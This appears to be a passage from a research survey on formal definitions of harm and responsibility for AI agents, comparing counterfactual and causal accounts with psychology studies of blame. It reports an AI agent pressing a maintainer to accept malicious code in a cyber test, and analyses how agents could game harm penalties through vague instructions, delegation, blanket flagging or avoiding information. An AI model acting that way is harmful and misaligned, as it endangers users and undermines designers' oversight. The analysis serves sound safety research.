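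But holding repairs fixed can penalise ordinary cooperation. Suppose an AI assistant spends $100 of its user's money on a train ticket for a work trip that is worth nothing to the user personally, and the user's employer repays the $100. With the repayment held fixed, the user would have been $100 richer without the purchase, so this routine expense counts as a path-specific harm of $100.

Counting the harm to everyone affected separates these two cases better than changing the routes does. Bob may be no worse off, but Alice's theft leaves Eve $K poorer. If Eve's utility is the money she has left, the total harm to both people is K. The employer gets a business trip for the $100, so if the trip is worth at least that much, the total harm of buying the ticket is zero. But if Alice robs Bob before Eve can, the same method gives the strange result that Alice's victim is Eve, who loses the clubs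 she would have stolen.

Before Alice acts, she may be unsure whether anyone will reimburse Bob. Suppose that Eve will do so with probability r, and that only Bob's losses count. The measures for stealing are:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Total expected harm | (1 − r) · K |
| Path-specific harm, with Eve's action held fixed | K |
| Blameworthiness, if φ is "Bob ends up poorer" | 1 − r |
| Expected responsibility, if φ is "Bob ends up poorer" | 1 − r |
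| Blameworthiness, if φ is "somebody steals from Bob" | 1 |

Eve's readiness to rob Bob herself didn't change expected responsibility, because Bob lost his clubs in every case. Here, expected responsibility falls as r rises, because an outcome that doesn't happen has no cause. A designer who uses a blame penalty can prevent the agent from relying on other people's generosity by defining φ as the theft rather than the final loss.

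### When others refuse to take part

Other agents can also prevent the damage by refusing to help. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes an AI agent that pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code during a cyber test. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting real-world harm. The test did not reflect normal use, because the institute had given the agents internet access and turned off some safeguards.

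An action can have a positive expected harm even if it turns out to cause none. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one maintainer in ten would accept such code, and that accepting it would cause the project's users 100 units of harm in total. If the default is to submit nothing, the expected harm of submitting the code is 10. The realised harm is 0 if the maintainer refuses the code and 100 if the maintainer accepts it.

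A penalty meant to guide the agent's choice must be based on the expected harm of 10. Penalising only realised harm would give the same average over many training runs, but nine runs in ten would carry no penalty, and the tenth would do the damage the designer wanted to prevent. The agent also needs a reasonable estimate of how often people refuse. If it wrongly believed that only one maintainer in a thousand would accept the code, it would calculate an expected harm of 0.1 instead of 10.

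Excluding paths through other agents also fails here. The maintainer's decision comes between the agent's request and the damage, so the path-specific harm to users is 0 even when the maintainer accepts. The agent could pressure any number of people without being penalised for what they then did.

If φ is "the project contains malicious code", submitting the code has a blameworthiness of 0.1. If φ is "the agent asks somebody to accept malicious code", the blameworthiness is 1 whatever the maintainer decides. The second definition of φ doesn't require an estimate of how vigilant people are. A harm penalty can cover the request itself only if the affected person's utility includes not being deceived or pressured.

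### Handing a decision to a human reviewer

An AI system can also delegate to a person who is supposed to supervise it. In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) consider a system that decides a case itself when confident and otherwise flags it for a human reviewer. They compare each mistake with what would have happened if a human had made every decision.

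If a human alone would have avoided the mistake, Qi and colleagues assign responsibility to the AI and whoever designed the flagging mechanism. If a human would have made the same mistake, they assign responsibility to the human if the AI flagged the case, and to the AI and the designer if it did not. They acknowledge that the last assignment seems counterintuitive, because flagging the case would have changed nothing, but argue that a responsible AI should always consider the possible benefit of asking for help.

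This has some appeal as a way to assign responsibility after a mistake, because the AI can't excuse failing to flag a case by pointing out that the reviewer would have been wrong too. But using it as a penalty would give the AI a reason to flag everything. Suppose the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, and the reviewer ignores its suggestions and is wrong in 10%. Flagging every case would double the number of mistakes, and the AI would be responsible for none of them.

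Counterfactual harm gives the same result if the default is to let the human decide, since flagging then does no harm. The degree of blameworthiness for flagging every case is 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05, because the AI could have made the better decision itself. But if people should have the final say even when they are less accurate, the designer may prefer an agent that incurs no blame for deferring to them.

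### How people divide responsibility between a human and an AI

Psychologists have asked people to judge cases in which one agent acts through another. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies with participants from the UK and the US. Each participant read a story in which a person and an AI system both contributed to hacking bank accounts, then rated each agent from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the result. Participants also rated how likely the losses would have been without each agent's contribution.

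The stories varied in who gave the instructions and how much the instructions specified. The average ratings for blame were:

| Story | Human's blame | AI's blame |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells the AI to make money by hacking accounts | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| A user tells the AI to make money, and the AI decides to hack | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49.4 | 73.2 |
| The AI tells a person to make money by hacking accounts | 86.5 | 57.2 |
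| The AI tells a person to make money, and the person decides to hack | 93.8 | 25.3 |

A user who orders the hacking gets far more blame than the AI that carries it out. A rule that excludes harm caused through another agent would excuse the user, but participants clearly did not. They thought the losses were about equally unlikely without the user and without the AI, so the 39-point gap in blame is not explained by how much the outcome depended on each. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the AI as having little freedom to refuse.

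In Carro and Lagnado's stories, an AI that gives an order receives less blame than a human who gives the same order, and less than the person who obeys. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found no such difference between humans and machines. Their participants blamed whichever agent had broken a norm, and blaming one agent more led them to blame the other less. The lower blame for the AI may therefore be particular to Carro and Lagnado's stories, which all concern one kind of crime.

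Copying the ratings into an objective would also create a bad incentive. The AI's blame falls from 57.2 to 25.3 when it asks only for money and leaves the person to think of the crime. An agent that expected this could reduce its penalty by giving vague instructions. The participants were not judging that kind of agent, since nothing in the vague request pointed to a crime. The degree of blameworthiness gives a vague request the same penalty as an explicit one if both are equally likely to lead to hacking.

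The ratings also changed when Carro and Lagnado described more of the participants in the chain. Adding a developer who had neglected or ignored safety tests lowered the ratings for the user but hardly affected those for the AI. In another study, they described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, the user's causal rating fell from 50.9 to 25.0, although the user's actions were the same.

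Carro and Lagnado report that the AI's causal rating fell too, from 79.5 to 68.7. However, 68.7 is the rating for the language model alone, and the tool's rating was 78.4. The comparison is also between different participants in different studies. Still, blameworthiness would not change if a designer described the same system in more detail, provided the probabilities stayed the same.

In *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg tested more directly whether people care what would have happened otherwise. Fifty participants watched 16 simulated car journeys, all of which ended in a late arrival. A human and an AI shared the driving, and at one point the human decided who would drive the rest of the way.

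The journeys came in pairs. The two looked the same, but a small difference in traffic meant that the opposite decision would have got the car there on time in only one of them. Participants rated the human's responsibility about 6.5 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, for the journey where it would have. The 95% interval runs from −0.75 to 13.8, so there may be no effect.

One model combined this counterfactual with how expected the opposite decision was. It predicted the average ratings of the human well, with a correlation of 0.83. Time spent driving was a better predictor of the average ratings of the AI, with a correlation of 0.96, though these ratings varied little between journeys. Participants also differed from one another. Time spent driving best predicted ratings of the human for 21 of the 50 participants, and the combined model for only 3. Average ratings may therefore fit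 a rule that few individuals follow.

Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* reports a study by Louis Longin and colleagues in which people saw basic AI assistants as sharing responsibility with their users, even though they strongly regarded the assistants as tools. Treating a helper as part of the agent that controls it would therefore only partly match people's views, because they also assign some responsibility to the helper.

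A designer might use a language model to automate these judgments. *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions* (Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) compared three language models with people in a collaborative task. The models mostly judged agents by how much they actually did, whereas people considered how hard the agents tried and could have tried. If a model that judged this way set the penalty, an agent might reduce it by having somebody else do the work.

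These studies can help predict how users, juries and regulators will react when an AI acts through somebody else. Carro and Lagnado note that legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense, so a company has a practical reason to care about the ratings. They describe their work as explanatory, not as a guide to how people should assign responsibility.

The ratings cannot show which penalty an agent should have. In both Carro and Lagnado's stories and the simulated journeys, participants knew that things had gone wrong, but an agent has to choose before it knows whether its helper will do damage or its request will be refused. The participants also judged past acts, so their answers could not show whether a penalty based on those judgments would make an agent delegate less or only choose its helpers and wording more carefully.

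## Definitions that combine causing, harming and believing

If Eve is certain to rob Bob anyway, Alice has an excuse for robbing him first under both total harm and blameworthiness, but not under measures based on actual causation. Of the two proposals that build on this, one defines harm in terms of causation and the other combines causation with what the agent believed.

### Harm as causing an outcome below a default

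In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers and colleagues replace the default action with a default utility, which is roughly how well off the person is entitled to expect to be. An action harms a person if:

1. the person's actual utility is below the default, and
2. taking that action rather than some alternative was an actual cause of this outcome rather than a better one.

The definitions use Halpern's 2015 definition of actual cause, which lets an analyst hold other facts at their actual values when changing the action. Suppose a military drone bombs a refugee camp by mistake just before rebels attack it. If the drone had held its fire, the rebels would have killed the same refugees. But if the analyst holds fixed the fact that the rebels did not kill them, the refugees survive without the bombing, so the drone counts as having harmed them.

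A stricter version adds a third condition: the alternative, with nothing held fixed at its actual value, would not have left the person worse off. In another example, Bob's self-driving car is about to hit a stationary car and swerves into a safety fence, which injures him slightly. The swerve harmed him, because he would have been unhurt if the car had not swerved and still had not hit the stationary car. It did not strictly harm him, because without the swerve he would have suffered worse injuries. Bob claims that he could have steered clear if the car had alerted him. If the modeller adds alerting Bob as an option and his claim is true, the swerve strictly harmed him.

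*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines harm in much the same way, without the stricter condition. *What it means for an event to harm* (2024) defends a causal account with a historical baseline, which usually means how well off the person was before the event. With this baseline, designers would not have to choose a default for each case, but they would miss some harms that involve withholding what a person is owed. If a clerk refuses to hand over golf clubs that Bob has already paid for, Bob is no worse off than he was a moment earlier, so the refusal would not count as harm.

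### The size of the harm

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, turn this definition into a number. Let u(o) be the person's actual utility, d the default, and u(o′) the utility of the better outcome. Then

harm = max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)}.

If several alternatives meet the second condition, the largest result counts. The formula measures how far the person's outcome falls below the default or the best available outcome, whichever is lower.

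In their main example, Alice's restaurant bill is $100. The waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100, and a 20% tip is customary, so the default utility is 0.2. The restaurant takes tips only in cash.

| Cash Alice has | Tip | Harm to the waiter |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5 | 0 |
| $5 | $1 | 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04 |
| $30 | $5 | 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15 |
| $30 | $20 or more | 0 |

If Alice has $30, an agent that maximises the waiter's utility would tip all of it, whereas an agent that minimises harm can stop at $20. The default limits how large a tip is needed to avoid harm, but the formula leaves out what the tip costs Alice. If Bob can save Tom only by giving up his own life, and the default is that Tom lives, letting Tom die still counts fully as harm. The causal account therefore has the same weakness that blameworthiness would have without its discount for cost.

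To judge an action in advance, one can average its harm over the possible situations. Suppose a patient can stay on a medication, with a utility of 0.5, or have surgery that kills them with probability p and otherwise cures them, with a utility of 1. If the default is full health, the formula gives an expected harm of 0.5 × (1 − p) for the medication and 0.5p for the surgery. (Beckers and colleagues give 0.5 and p, which lead to the same choice.) An agent that only minimises harm therefore operates if p is below 0.5. If the default is instead 0.5, because the patient is used to the medication, the medication does no harm, and the agent refuses to operate even if the surgery kills only one patient in a million.

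Beckers and colleagues also allow a designer to reweight the probabilities, because people often ignore very small risks. In their example, a driverless car has a one in a million chance of a fatal crash at the speed limit, and half that chance at 80% of the limit. Minimising expected harm favours the slower speed, but most people prefer the faster one. Treating both probabilities as zero reproduces that preference. If the figures apply to each trip, a fleet driving at the limit would kill about 500 more people in a billion trips than one driving at the slower speed.

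### The two treatments under the causal account

The two accounts give different figures for the treatment model. Here the default utility is that of survival:

| Action | Counterfactual harm, default no treatment | Harm on the causal account |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0.46 |
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Beckers and colleagues calculate the figures for the two drugs. Applying their method to no treatment gives 0.46. On their analysis, treatment 2 causes every death that follows it, even in patients the disease would have killed, because the drug kills them first. Treatment 1 causes a death only if treatment 2 would have saved the patient.

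An agent that minimises causal harm therefore chooses treatment 1. If treatment 1 is out of stock, the agent gives treatment 2, because withholding it would cause more deaths. Comparing each action with the best alternative removed the reason to prefer treatment 1, but the causal account seems to restore it.

The gap between 0.16 and 0.20 comes from the 4% of patients whom neither drug can save, and it depends on how the modeller describes the allergy. Beckers and colleagues claim that if these patients die after treatment 1, freezing facts cannot make them survive under treatment 2. But if the model includes a variable for the allergic reaction, an analyst can freeze the absence of a reaction, which is a fact under treatment 1. If treatment 2 would otherwise have cured the disease, these patients then survive under it, so treatment 1 counts as a cause of their deaths too. Both drugs then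 have a harm of 0.20, and the agent again has no reason to prefer treatment 1.

Richens and colleagues object to assigning any harm to treatment 1, since no patient does worse on it than with no treatment. If another drug would have worked better for someone, doctors normally call treatment 1 less effective for that person, not harmful. This is a fair point about how people describe medicines, but it matters less for a penalty meant to guide a choice between them.

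### The drowning soldier and the deterring golf club

Richens and colleagues accept that a harmful action must cause a bad outcome, but deny that causing one is enough to make an action harmful. In their first counterexample, an officer does not try to rescue a drowning soldier, whom one of two enemy sharpshooters would kill either way.

The default utility must be higher than the utility of death, because otherwise even the sharpshooter who fired did no harm. Holding the other sharpshooter's inaction fixed makes the officer an actual cause of the death, so the causal account implies that the officer harmed the soldier.

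The stricter definition doesn't clear the officer. Richens and colleagues claim that it ignores frozen facts, which would clear him, but its extra condition requires only that the alternative would not have been worse for the soldier. The soldier dies either way, so the condition is met.

One possible defence is to treat the sharpshooters' actions as parts of a single outcome. Beckers and colleagues do not let an analyst freeze only part of an outcome, so the officer would no longer count as having harmed the soldier. But treating Eve's robbery the same way would again give Alice an excuse for robbing Bob first.

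In the second counterexample, Alice keeps a golf club that would have deterred Eve from robbing Bob had she given it to him. Let Bob's utility be 0 if Eve robs him, 1 if she doesn't and he has no club, and 1.2 if she doesn't and he has one. A natural default is 1. Eve's robbery then has a harm of 1, but so does Alice's decision to keep her club, because min(1, 1.2) − 0 = 1. In the ordinary omission problem, where there is no robber, the same default correctly gives Alice's decision a harm of 0.

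The problem with a default utility is that it is set for the person affected, so it applies to everyone's actions alike. A default action is set for the agent, so it can reflect that Eve has a duty not to rob Bob, while Alice has no duty to give him anything.

Using a default utility can also make the definition miss harms. If somebody reimburses Bob after a theft, Bob does not end up below an ordinary default, so the definition does not count the theft as harm. Similarly, Richens and colleagues point out that a lottery winner who loses half the jackpot to a thief may still be very well off. To count that theft as harm, the designer would have to raise the default along with the winnings.

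### The criticisms of the counterfactual definition

Beckers and colleagues have three main complaints about the definition used by Richens and colleagues. The first is that it relies on the but-for test, which fails whenever a backup cause would have produced the same outcome. Richens and colleagues reply that but-for comparisons are standard in causal inference. They add that Halpern's definition of cause would rule out their identity linking harm, benefit and expected utility, as well as their theorem about factual objectives. These are good reasons to keep total harm as a statistical measure, but they do not show that Alice did Bob no harm. Richens and colleagues themselves conclude that Alice harmed Bob, by holding Eve's action fixed.

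The second complaint is that the default action never counts as harmful. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is no treatment, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a baseline, but their penalty can still lead an agent to withhold the only available treatment. The causal account is better here because it assigns a figure of 0.46 to no treatment.

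The third complaint is that Richens and colleagues do not explain how to choose the causal routes in path-specific harm, so an analyst can choose routes that give the desired result. Richens and colleagues reply that path-specific treatment effects also leave this choice to the user. The definition by Beckers and colleagues does not require choosing routes, but it gives the modeller similar freedom over the variables, the available actions and the default. In one of their examples, Veronica pulls Betty out of a river and breaks her arm. Whether Veronica harmed Betty depends on whether the modeller thinks a gentler rescue was possible. If so, the answer also depends on whether the default is that Betty escapes unhurt or that she drowns.

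The same freedom affects cases where one agent acts through another. Suppose Alice pays Eve to rob Bob, although Eve would have robbed him anyway. If the model has a single variable for Eve's robbery, Alice did not cause it, because the variable has the same value whether or not she pays. If the model has separate variables for a paid robbery and an unprompted one, the analyst can hold fixed that no unprompted robbery occurred, and under that condition Alice caused Bob's loss.

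The default matters in the same way when Alice shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death. She harmed him, though not strictly, if the default is that he survives, but she did not harm him if the default is a painless death. With the second default, however, if Eve tortured Bob to death, the harm would include only his suffering and not the loss of his life.

### The cost of computing causal harm

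Like other measures based on actual causation, the causal account requires a search for facts to freeze. Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether an action harmed someone is DP-complete, and so at least as hard as any problem in NP. Calculating the size of the harm is also intractable in general. With 20 yes-or-no variables that could be frozen, there are about a million sets to check for each alternative in each situation, and with 50 there are about 10¹⁵.

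Beckers and colleagues expect most useful models to be small, and they suspect that symmetries will simplify many of the large ones. They also observe that the but-for test, which doesn't require searching for facts to hold fixed, is often enough. Richens and colleagues are unconvinced, because even their simple model of drug doses has continuous actions and outcomes, and people often use machine learning because they cannot list every possibility.

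The dose model is a weak example, because it has no intermediate events to freeze and a computer can easily search over doses. The objection is stronger for an agent that works among many other agents, since each of their choices adds a variable. The but-for test also fails most often in these cases.

### Beckers's definition of responsibility

Alice knew nothing about Eve's plan when she kept her golf club, but the causal account ignores her ignorance. Beckers takes beliefs into account in his definition of responsibility, which revises Braham and van Hees's condition. An agent is responsible for φ if its action caused φ and it believed that some alternative

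- would have made φ less likely, or
- would have left φ equally likely but made the agent less likely to cause it.

Minimising the probability of φ therefore comes first, and minimising the probability of causing it matters only in a tie.

Beckers also changes the test for causation. On his version of the NESS test, an action causes φ if a chain of NESS causes leads from the action to φ, and some alternative would not have led to φ along the same chain or part of it. He rejects Halpern's definition partly because of a case in which a leader orders his gang to join him in shooting a victim. They all fire at once, and any one shot would have killed the victim. On Halpern's definition, only the leader caused the death, because nobody would have fired without his decision. An AI helper that carried out a harmful instruction alongside the agent that gave it would likewise not count as a cause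 of the harm. On Beckers's definition, each gang member's shot is a cause of the death.

### When the two aims conflict

To show why the probability of the outcome should come first, Beckers describes two assassins who each control a switch connected to a bomb, which explodes if either switch is on. If only the first switch is on, detonators 1 and 3 both work. If only the second is on, only detonator 2 works, and if both are on, only detonator 3 works. The second assassin thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the first will turn on his switch.

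| Second assassin's choice | Probability of an explosion | Probability that his choice causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Turn his switch on | 1 | 0.4 |
| Leave it off | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If the second assassin turns his switch on, he causes the explosion only when the first assassin leaves the other switch off. If he leaves his switch off and the first assassin turns the other one on, his choice still counts as a cause, because it allows detonator 1 to work. An agent that minimised only the probability of causing the explosion would therefore turn the switch on and make the explosion certain. Under Beckers's rule, he would correctly leave it off.

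The second part of the rule makes Alice responsible if she robs Bob, even when Eve is certain to rob him, because Alice can avoid being the cause by leaving him alone.

Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility, which compares the chosen action with the alternative that makes φ least likely. If alternatives tie, the comparison uses the one least likely to cause φ. The degree is the difference in the probability of φ, plus α times the difference in the probability of causing φ, where α is a weight the designer chooses. The second difference counts as zero if it is negative. An agent that does not meet the test for responsibility has a degree of zero. The second assassin's degree for turning on his switch is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If Eve would have robbed Bob with probability q, Alice's degree is 1 − q + α, so she is never fully excused if α is above zero.

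### A very small reduction in probability

The priority rule works less well when the agent can make φ only slightly less likely, and only by an act that might itself cause φ. Suppose a gunman will kill a hostage with probability 0.900. An AI agent can intervene only by firing first, which will certainly stop the gunman but will kill the hostage with probability 0.899.

Since firing makes the hostage's death slightly less likely, the agent has no responsibility for firing, even though the shot would probably kill the hostage. It can be responsible only for holding fire, so an agent that simply minimises responsibility will shoot.

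The degree of responsibility for holding fire is only 0.001 if holding fire counts as a cause of the death exactly when firing would have saved the hostage. If the penalty were proportional to this degree, a modest drawback to firing could be enough to make the agent hold fire. Raising α would not help, because firing is more likely than holding fire to cause the death, so the second difference counts as zero.

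A harm penalty leads to a different decision. Suppose the default is to hold fire and the two risks are independent. Firing then has a 0.1 × 0.899 ≈ 0.09 probability of killing a hostage the gunman would have spared. If the hostage's life has a value of 1 in the objective, the harm-penalised agent holds fire whenever λ is above about 0.011. If firing would kill the hostage only when the hostage would have died anyway, it does no harm and this agent also fires.

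A designer could replace the priority rule with a weighted sum of the probability of φ and the probability of causing it. Under the same assumptions, the agent holds fire if the weight on causing is more than about 1/800 of the weight on the outcome. In the bomb example, the assassin leaves his switch off if the weight on causing is less than twice the weight on the outcome. Any weight between these limits gives the intuitive answer in both cases, but the designer has another number to choose.

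### Whether the two proposals remove the divergences

Both proposals hold Alice to account for robbing Bob before Eve can, but they differ when the agent fails to prevent something. Using the earlier utilities for the golf club, and 1 for keeping the other goods or surviving, the measures are:

| Case | Total harm | Causal account | Blameworthiness | Beckers's degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice robs Bob, knowing that Eve otherwise would | 0 | 1 | 0 | α |
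| The officer stays on the bank, knowing about both sharpshooters | 0 | 1 | 0 | α |
| Alice keeps her club, unaware of Eve's plan | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Alice keeps her club, knowing Eve's plan | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 + α |

Beckers's definition clears Alice when she doesn't know about Eve, which the causal account of harm cannot do, but it doesn't clear the officer, at least on the equations that Richens and colleagues give. In their model, a soldier dies without rescue even if nobody shoots. So on Beckers's test, staying on the bank is a cause of the death, and attempting a rescue is not.

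Neither proposal resolves the conflict over the stop switch. An agent that minimises its responsibility guards the switch, because guarding minimises the chance that anyone will disable the switch. The causal account also favours guarding if the default is a working switch, but the harm-penalised agent works alone.

If guarding is impossible, both proposals rate working alone and delegating as equal, because the switch fails equally often either way and both proposals count omissions as causes. So neither proposal suits a designer who wants the agent to avoid contributing to the damage but doesn't want to require it to prevent other people from causing it.

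### Avoiding responsibility for harmful outcomes

Beckers suggests that an AI system could try to avoid becoming responsible for harmful outcomes, and notes that the causal account of harm would fit easily into his definition of responsibility. The designated outcome φ would then be that somebody suffers harm, which would cover losses the designer had not listed, such as blindness caused by a treatment that prevents death. But the degree of responsibility measures probabilities, so the designer would have to multiply it by the size of the harm to distinguish a bruise from a death.

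Such an objective would need a default utility for each person affected, because the default determines which losses count as harm. It would also need a precise description of the outcome φ. If φ is that at least one person suffers harm, then when an agent cannot save one person, the penalty gives it no further reason to avoid harming a second. A separate φ for each person would avoid this problem.

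The designer would also have to choose a theory of causation, since Halpern's and Beckers's definitions give different results for the obedient gang. Trial results are enough to apply the first part of Beckers's rule, but the second part depends on causation and generally requires a causal model too.

Finally, the objective must specify a belief state. Bellot and colleagues define a version of causal harm relative to an AI's internal model, which may differ from the true one. Using the agent's own beliefs would again reward the agent for avoiding information. In the golf-club case, Alice could avoid both the penalty and the loss of her club by never finding out about Eve's plan.
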